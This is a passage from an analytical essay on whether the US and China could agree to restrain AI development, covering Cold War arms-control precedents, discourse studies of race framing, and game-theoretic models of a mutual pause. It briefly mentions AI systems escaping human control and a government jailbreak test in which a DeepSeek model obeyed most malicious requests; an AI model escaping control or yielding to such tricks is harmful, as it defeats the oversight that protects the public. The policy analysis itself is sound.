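Rival powers can restrain a technology without first agreeing to put humanity above the nation. They must believe that each is safer if both accept limits, and the terms must not leave either exposed at any stage. The humanity framing can still help put a subject on the agenda, as it did in 1945. Sears might not have objected much to this. Belfield credits him with seeing that national survival requires humanity's survival, and Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential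 security*, similarly observes that national security and humanity's security are often intertwined. But if they are, the thesis probably separates its competing narratives too sharply, because leaders could accept both in the agreements of 1972.

### How well the agreements held

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that Belfield describes as the largest ever and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. Belfield asks whether the convention should count as a success. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the leak only in 1992.

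The convention has no inspectorate, so there was little to stop this. By Sears's definition, which requires a response to reduce the danger, the agreement failed during the Cold War in the country where it mattered most. It has since been more effective, in that governments do not openly defy it. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a prize-competition paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that synthetic biology and AI are outpacing the convention's definition of a biological weapon.

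The missile-defence treaty had a better record. Each side could photograph the other's launchers and radars from space. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar in a location the treaty prohibited. After years of denials, the Soviet Union admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear states.

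The preambles of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both invoked mankind, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the convention. The missile treaty worked for thirty years, probably mainly because the superpowers could check compliance and each expected to lose if it broke the treaty and the other responded in kind. The American withdrawal shows that restraint based on national interest lasts only as long as both governments see that interest in the same way.

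### Who speaks for humanity

If national interests can change, it might seem safer to base restraint on humanity's interests. Sears (2020) argued for this in an earlier article, *Existential Security*, which proposes that security policy should protect humankind from dangers of its own making that could end civilisation or cause extinction. States and global institutions would both contribute through mutual restraint and resilience. Sears thought that applying the ordinary idea of national security to such dangers could make them worse.

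Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, credit Sears with the first serious attempt to connect security theory with the study of existential risk, but they distrust the result. Somebody has to decide what humanity is, what threatens it and which exceptional measures will save it. In practice, they argue, a global security elite may make these decisions within the existing hierarchy of states, and the interests of the strongest may be mistaken for everyone's. Governments have previously justified wars and interventions as the protection of human life. They also point out that Sears assumed the logic of security would work the same way for the planet as for the nation, although it developed around sovereign states and enemies.

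A second worry builds on Corry's distinction between threats and risks. Hobson and Corry see no obvious limit to security measures that extend to everything that makes disaster possible, which could include almost any research or technology. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance.

Sears partly recognized the problem. In a message Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his own work had been "guilty of papering-over difference". His framework offers some protection, because a country that must restrain itself as much as its rivals gains less from claiming to speak for humanity. But this protection depends on the terms of the agreement. The Baruch Plan also promised mutual restraint, yet it would have left the American monopoly in place until the last stage.

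The danger may still be real, and humanity may still need protection. The criticism is strongest against arrangements in which one state or a small group decides when others have broken the rules, and much weaker against equal limits that every party can check.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of their comparisons do not require the two technologies to be alike. A policy that worked for uranium but would fail for AI is still a useful warning, and the Baruch Plan at least shows that governments can take radical proposals seriously. But several differences between the technologies affect whether rivals would accept limits on AI.

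One difference is ownership. In 1946 the American government controlled the bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman had something to offer. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to advance the science whatever governments did. That probably goes too far, since a government can license or stop a company. But companies have investors, customers and lobbyists, who add to the domestic interests that, in Sears's theory, can turn a state against restraint.

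AI also has far more uses than atomic energy did in the 1940s. The economic value of atomic energy was uncertain then, while AI is already part of much of the economy, so a broad limit on AI would cost more. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by banning a purpose, so a laboratory may keep dangerous germs to make vaccines but not to make weapons. Banning a purpose would not prevent loss of control, because a company with peaceful intentions could still build an AI system that nobody could shut down.

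Limits on AI would also be harder to check than limits on missiles, since software is less visible than a launcher. The danger is also harder to picture, because everyone who negotiated in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident can seem theoretical or even fantastic.

Some of the differences favour restraint. Deogin points out that nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up a weapon the other lacked, the obstacle that defeated the Baruch Plan. In reply, Clare quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* that an agreement on restraint would be unstable, because a country that broke it and reached superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond.

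The disagreement is largely about how much each further advance is worth. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable plateau for AI. If officials came to believe that a sufficiently powerful system would escape their control, they would have a reason to stop before building one, but they would not know exactly when. The summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt, comparing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

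## What studies of speeches and policy documents find

Sears argues that much depends on which description of a danger prevails inside each great power. Several researchers have tried to determine which description of AI prevails in the United States by collecting statements about it by officials, scientists and companies and counting or classifying the words.

### Who uses which framing

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They then sorted the texts by whether the language was about threats or risks in Corry's sense, and by whether the thing to be protected was the nation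 or humanity.

Government bodies disagreed with one another. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, wrote mainly about threats. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in its report and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. Most scientific groups spoke for humanity, but some used threat language and others used risk language. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, counts as threat language. The statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, count as risk language because the scientists asked for research and international governance rather than emergency powers.

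Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate explains much of this. They also suggest that the party in power matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call that evidence inconclusive. It may be weaker than they realise, because they probably misdated one of the documents. They cite the commission's report as its 2019 interim report and count 696 references to China in it. Aradau and Bunz (2022) count 604 in a commission report of over 700 pages, which must be the 2021 final report. The interim report was far shorter and could hardly have mentioned China more often, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells probably coded the final report, which came out under Biden.

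The most useful numbers in the article show which codes turned up together.

| Code | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 0 | 18 |
| Security | 29 | 25 |

Mentions of catastrophe appear alongside control and regulation but never the military, while mentions of an adversary appear alongside the military and almost never regulation. Both appear alongside "security" about equally often. The counts are small, and "control" may cover export controls as well as control over an AI system, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the race and catastrophe framings led people towards different remedies.

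Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not conclude that national framings are always harmful. A government that fears AI-designed germs may impose safeguards that also protect other countries, and several governments might each want to keep their monopoly on force if AI became hard to control. In their view, whether speakers present AI as a threat to the nation or to humanity matters less than how they describe the threat and which measures follow. This argument supports the sovereignty framing in principle, but it is not a result of their coding, and they identify no text in their sample that makes the sovereignty case.

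Official rules give another picture. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's order and the European Union's AI Act. Their program moved a window of 15 words through each text, one word at a time, and recorded which terms fell inside it together. To measure how closely two terms x and y are associated, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

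NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p is the share of windows that contain a given term or, for a pair, both terms. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. "Safety" was closest to "health" in the European texts (0.517), to "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and to "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use "safety" to mean different things: certifying a product in Europe, tuning a system to work reliably in the United States, and protecting social order in China.

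The American link between "safety" and "robustness" rests on very little data. In Guo and Zhang's tables, "robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". A single occurrence of a word falls inside 15 successive windows of the length used, so "robustness" probably occurs once in the whole American sample. Their counts and formula imply that this sample has only about 2,000 windows, against some 7,400 for Europe and 6,200 for China. The European link between "safety" and "health" is much better supported, with 715 shared windows.

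Guo and Zhang's list of leading American terms includes neither China nor a race. This doesn't contradict Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who searched government websites for documents that linked AI to national security, risk or emerging threats, and so found a good deal about adversaries. Guo and Zhang chose texts about governance and found education, employment and finance. Neither sample shows how common the race framing is in Washington as a whole. Guo and Zhang go too far when they say their findings undermine explanations based on power competition, because two governments can think of AI differently when they regulate it and still compete fiercely for the same chips.

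### The arms race as a clash of cultures

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) followed American talk of an "AI arms race" with China from 2017 to 2023. McInerney collected articles through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "China US AI competition", for a timeline at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and read them closely instead of coding them. McInerney quotes one estimate that Google returned fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018.

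Speakers often described the contest as one between civilisations. A journalist who worked as a correspondent for the security commission attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and to a public that accepts strong central authority. In 2023 an Air Force general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' because American society is Judeo-Christian. McInerney likens such talk to American alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s and to the older "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian peoples would overrun the West. McInerney argues that the same thinking leads to people of Chinese descent being treated as extensions of the Chinese state. One example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

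Describing the rivalry with China as one between civilisations implies that it cannot end in a bargain, as a rivalry between interests can. An official who sees it this way will regard a joint pause as impossible and may never ask what terms Beijing would accept. Americans said similar things about the Soviet Union, but its leaders later accepted limits on missile defence.

McInerney's method cannot show how much of the coverage is racial. Seven of the eight search phrases named both China and the US, and the eighth was "AI arms race", so the alerts would have missed most articles that discussed AI without mentioning China or a race. The China Initiative is a parallel rather than an effect, since it dealt with espionage in general and nobody has shown that talk about AI produced it.

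### Companies and the argument against regulation

He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and found that critics often argue that the story serves technology firms and defence contractors. The best material on this is what the firms have told the government.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to this argument, the country that leads in AI will be secure and rules slow the leader down, so each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri rejects the argument's three premises: that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow companies down, and that going faster makes a country safer overall.

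Companies made versions of this argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, partly on security grounds. Anthropic also wrote of keeping American dominance, but it wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful system quickly, which is a form of added oversight. Abiri selects quotations without counting them, so the article shows that companies argue this way but not how much they rely on the argument.

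According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article Transformer published in May 2026, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Fear of China seems unlikely to be the main reason an AI company wants cheaper access to books.

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how leading laboratories moved within about two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of a contest between nations. Her main example is a *Washington Post* article by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in which "we" refers to both Altman and the United States, making the company's interest hard to separate from the country's.

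Transformer traces the practice back further, to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran television and Facebook advertisements with the same theme, and an OpenAI executive and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China. Defence firms used the argument to ask for contracts rather than looser rules.

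Transformer is not a neutral source. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic. However, most of the statements the article quotes are public.

By 2026 people were using China as an argument against slowing AI down in general. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that industry allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI's existential threat alongside two Chinese scholars, and that some people blamed Chinese propaganda for opposition to data centres. Experts told Semafor that China was unlikely to be driving that opposition in any meaningful way. A few weeks later OpenAI reported that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates on AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling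 in America's AI Debate*, treats this finding as vindication. Both accounts can be right, because a propaganda campaign can exist without changing many minds.

Nearly all these examples concern regulation rather than a pause. The most direct use of the race framing against a pause in Abiri's material is 2023 testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei warned Congress of grave threats to national security from AI within two to three years, but also said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. There is plenty of textual evidence that the race framing serves opponents of regulation, but less that it defeats demands for a pause, perhaps because few legislators were proposing one and companies have seldom needed to argue against it.

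### Did the words change any decisions?

Studies of texts can establish who said what, to whom, how often and in what context. They can also show when a change occurred, as Werner does, but they cannot show that the words changed a listener's decision.

Opponents of SB 1047 used the China argument, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but counting advertisements can't show whether the race framing influenced him. His stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. That may have been his real reason, or he may have privately worried about China or about companies leaving California.

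At least one listener was not persuaded. Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. According to Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. A corpus of speeches would include Altman's claim but not the official's reaction, which is what counts under the theory.

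Officials under Biden used the race framing to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible, so that the world would depend on it. Since the framing was used to support opposite policies, it cannot by itself explain either one. The officials' beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive probably mattered too, as did the companies they knew. Yet neither administration ordered a pause in AI development. The race framing may affect which policies officials consider more than which of those they choose. That influence is especially hard to find in speeches and policy documents, because they rarely mention the options that were left out.

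Some evidence from inside government is consistent with this. Transformer cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Stronger evidence would require drafts, internal memos or interviews showing that an official considered a pause and rejected it because of China.

### *Situational Awareness* and its critics

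Texts are also difficult to classify when one person holds both framings. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) criticizes many of the big players for wanting to believe in both the race and the catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known attempt to reconcile the two.

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, which would greatly speed up progress and soon produce superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much cleverer than people, and he says that things could go wrong during such an "intelligence explosion". But he also argues that whoever gets through it first would gain a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset. A lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making the systems safe at the critical moment, while a lead of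 one or two months would leave no time for this. He concludes that the country should build faster, guard its laboratories against Chinese spies and eventually bring the work into a government project.

The risk of losing control of AI has become a reason to race. Aschenbrenner wants the option to slow down, but only near the end of the race and while ahead. His argument depends heavily on the technical belief that researchers could solve the control problem within months if they had the time. Anyone who expects it to take decades has little reason to value a two-year lead.

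Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class Aschenbrenner's essay as national and threat-based, with the United States representing the "free world". Deogin's reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, reaches the same conclusion by counting terms. "National security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. The counts are fair but understate how seriously Aschenbrenner takes loss of control, which gets its own chapter under the name "superalignment".

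Deogin mainly argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps create the future it presents as a prediction. By Aschenbrenner's own figures, superintelligence will be hugely expensive, perhaps too expensive for anyone without government backing. Governments will pay only if they believe their survival depends on it, and Aschenbrenner tries to persuade them that it does. Deogin argues that without this persuasion there might be much more time, and a pause would have fewer downsides. Deogin also finds the case against pausing circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words as clearly not the way, uses that to support the race, and elsewhere gives the race as the reason nobody can pause.

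Deogin also doubts that a government which had built superintelligence in the name of survival would then use its lead to stop for six months and work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and American officials in the Cold War feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A rival might also attack before the Americans finished if it believed that superintelligence would cancel its nuclear deterrent. The doubt about the pause seems to me Deogin's strongest historical objection, since Aschenbrenner's whole case for safety depends on the government pausing.

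It is unclear whether the prophecy fulfilled itself. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The timing suggests that the essay may have had some influence, but Altman was already using the same comparison seven years earlier, so the essay was hardly its only possible source. The claim also applies to China. Werner points out that Beijing hears what American companies tell Washington, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted, even if it is not racing now. Werner cites a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund announced in May 2024, but that fund was the third of its kind and followed American export controls, so it looks more like a response to those controls than to anything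 said about a race.

Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, came to manage over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but doesn't make it wrong.

Some readers defended Aschenbrenner's essay in online discussions that summer. One critic, who accepted much of his forecast, had complained that the essay seemed designed to make its story come true, with its talk of an inevitable outcome and a small circle of people who understood. Another reader replied that these were claims of fact, and that anyone who thought them false should say why. A commenter on Deogin's essay agreed that Aschenbrenner had not justified the word "inevitable" but still thought he was more likely to be right than wrong about the best course. The commenter added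 that the opposite conclusion was not inevitable either.

The reply that matters most for a coalition came from a commenter who was moving towards Aschenbrenner's side. The commenter saw too much opposition to any sensible measure and no way past it without talking to national security people. To the commenter, Trump looked likely to return to office, his running mate J. D. Vance seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and security officials might have influence with Republicans that scientists lacked. Deogin answered that national security had a very poor record with dangers of this kind, and that one could appeal to other things Republicans cared about. The commenter then asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a shared sense of danger to humanity was likely. The commenter was proposing only outreach to security officials, not a Manhattan Project for AI, but expected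 the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to such a project.

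## Does pausing AI hand the lead to China?

Aschenbrenner makes a common argument against a pause. He claims that China will not stop if the United States does, that the country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage, and that a Chinese advantage would be worse than the risk of continuing to develop AI. Someone who rejects only one of these claims can still support a pause.

The answer also depends on whether the pause is unilateral, with only the United States stopping, or mutual and verified, with China stopping too and each government able to check on the other. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the response of the American Enterprise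 Institute, a Washington think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, points out that most campaigners want a mutual pause. Even Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme group, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

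### Would China carry on?

If the United States alone paused AI development, China would almost certainly continue. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) points out that China is the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI, and that its government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

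There is less evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". Chinese planners expect to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they accept being a year or two behind and try to put AI into factories, robots and drones before the Americans do. A government that expected superintelligence soon would be unlikely to accept a two-year gap. But Alexander's account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

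China's progress also depends partly on America's. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling American chips, renting computing power abroad and carrying out "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. If that is right, an American pause would leave them less to copy. They would probably slow down, but they would not stop, and a long enough pause would let them overtake the American laboratories. China's conduct as a competitor is a poor guide to how it would behave under an agreement.

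### How large is the American lead?

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the best American models were several months or more ahead of China's, but called such estimates uncertain. Late that year the best open-weight models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download, still trailed by some months. The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

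In 2025 Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. American models are only months ahead, presumably because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent access to them and copy American models. Anthropic believes that stopping all three could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. When its paper appeared, American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A rule of November 2026 has narrowed that gap.

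A six-month unilateral pause could use up most or all of a lead of several months, but at most half of a lead of 12 months or longer. People who want the United States to be able to slow down on its own therefore have a reason to support chip controls as a way to extend that lead, even if they dislike talk of a race.

Safety rules would reduce the American lead far less than a pause would. Alexander looked at bills such as California's SB 53, which make the largest developers publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report the results. He estimated that the testing would cost each company $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of rules and concluded that together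 they would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to roughly 9.8-fold.

By his figures, chip policy matters much more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the United States would add about twice as much.

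The forecast for GPT-6 is the weakest part of this estimate. Testing for $25 million is 2.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Even so, under any plausible correction, safety rules would reduce the American lead less than selling the chips would. The estimate is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing requirements. It does not support a unilateral pause, because a pause would sacrifice time rather than money.

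### Would a lead be decisive?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly, because a rival could keep up with gradual gains or interfere before they added up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, and experts disagree about whether it could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

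Anthropic argues more modestly that the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line, and it expects a continuing contest over who sets the rules for AI. But it expects a lead to compound, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It also says that armed forces will deploy new capabilities in weeks, not years.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes that AI will change national power quickly. He has studied more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy, and all spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. Ding adds that China is often slow to adopt technology. For example, its businesses use cloud computing at half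 the American rate. If AI took ten years to affect national power, a six-month delay would matter little.

Ding accepts that AI might spread faster if it begins to improve itself, but he gives the possibility little weight and jokes that AGI is always two years away. A reader objected that this ignores how much AI could improve in a short time. That objection is stronger now that AI agents do much of the engineering in AI laboratories. It is weaker against Ding's point about institutions, because an army still has to retrain people, change its procedures and learn to trust a new system, however quickly somebody else invents it.

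### Is a Chinese lead worse than losing control?

Dictators need people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic fears that AI would remove this limit, one of the few on authoritarian rule. That is a serious reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But anyone arguing against a pause has to compare a Chinese lead with the chance that nobody controls the most powerful systems.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks less risky than holding back. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in loss of control. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China builds it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which they consider equally bad. They would then build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse their decision, even if they considered Chinese dominance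 just as bad as they do now.

People have disagreed about whether defeat by a rival is worse than risking human extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. During the Second World War, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

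Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. China would then have reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished, as Deogin also warns. Without tight security, China could keep up by stealing the research, but tight security would give it more reason to strike. A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and the rapid progress behind such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Finally, whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the United States as easily as China, so winning might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

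The danger of war is the most doubtful of these. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes, leaders tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. That could change if everyone could see one side's systems rapidly improving themselves. The argument as a whole applies only to people who believe in a decisive advantage, and Anthropic can want a lead without believing in one. But if no advantage is decisive, the United States could later win back whatever it lost in a short pause.

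### A worked example

Game theory helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Using invented numbers, if both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 2.5. But if either state races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20 instead.

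A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*. This is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 8%.

| Expected result for State A | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.375 | 0.25 |
| A holds back, B races | −1 | −2 |

At 5% the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each state gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.375 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. At 10% it is an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each state does best by holding back if it is sure its rival will too, and races only if it expects the rival to race. In both games, if B races, A does better by racing too than by pausing alone.

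In the assurance game, holding back is the better choice for each state only if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. If *p* is 10%, A must think there is at least an 82% chance that B will hold back. If *p* is 20%, a 40% chance is enough.

The framings differ partly over *p*. An official who accepts the race framing and considers loss of control far-fetched is in the left-hand column, and would think it foolish for the US to promise to stop and doubt any Chinese promise to do so. Someone who accepts the sovereignty or humanity framing is in the right-hand column or beyond it. The framings also differ over how bad losing would be. If defeat by China counts as −10 instead of 0, the 8% threshold does not change, but at a *p* of 10% each state must be 93% sure that the other will stop. Two officials could therefore agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about a treaty.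 The humanity framing may also treat the catastrophe as worse. At −100 instead of −20, racing alone stops being attractive once *p* passes about 2%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general version of this threshold. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to reach 50% before a mutual pause becomes stable. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that leaders might also value winning enormously, for instance if they expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

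### What the published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, built a similar game in which countries choose between normal and accelerated development. It therefore says more about pacing than about a full stop. The first country to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A cautious country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating one that accelerates, and acceleration by either costs both of them *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

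(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Cooperation can be stable if the shared loss is larger than what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because cheating then brings a smaller immediate gain and the other side has time to retaliate. So an agreement is probably easier to keep if governments make it early than if they wait until superintelligence looks close. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, similarly finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

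Roussel and colleagues' model allows one state to be ahead, which makes it more useful for the American case. They assume a 15% chance that a racing state's system escapes control if that state wins. In a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while an equal rival raced only if catastrophe were about nine times as bad as winning is good.

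The result changes if one state has an 88% chance of winning. The leader then prefers a mutual pause however small the cost of catastrophe, since it expects to win anyway. The follower agrees only if catastrophe is at least about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because racing is its only chance to overtake the leader. If the United States is well ahead, China should be harder to persuade to accept a mutual pause, although the debate in Washington usually assumes that Americans have more to lose from one.

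None of these models can determine *p*. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards alike, but people in Washington don't agree on them even among themselves, let alone with people in Beijing.

### Building a lead or threatening the leader

Anthropic wants a large American lead partly for safety. It argues that if the two countries are level, companies will skip tests and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also thinks China will be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead, and it has little confidence in Chinese safety practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When an American government test used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

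Ding doubts that a large American lead makes the world safer. He also objects that Anthropic offers only two futures, one led by democracies and the other by authoritarians, although American and Chinese AI are already mixed together. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, which partly supports each side, a lead makes the leader less tempted to race, as Anthropic hopes, but the follower less willing to pause. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look for independent support for its argument.

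Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) propose to stop anyone from getting far ahead. They argue that states have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival controls it, so they will threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to building one, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already roughly describes the situation.

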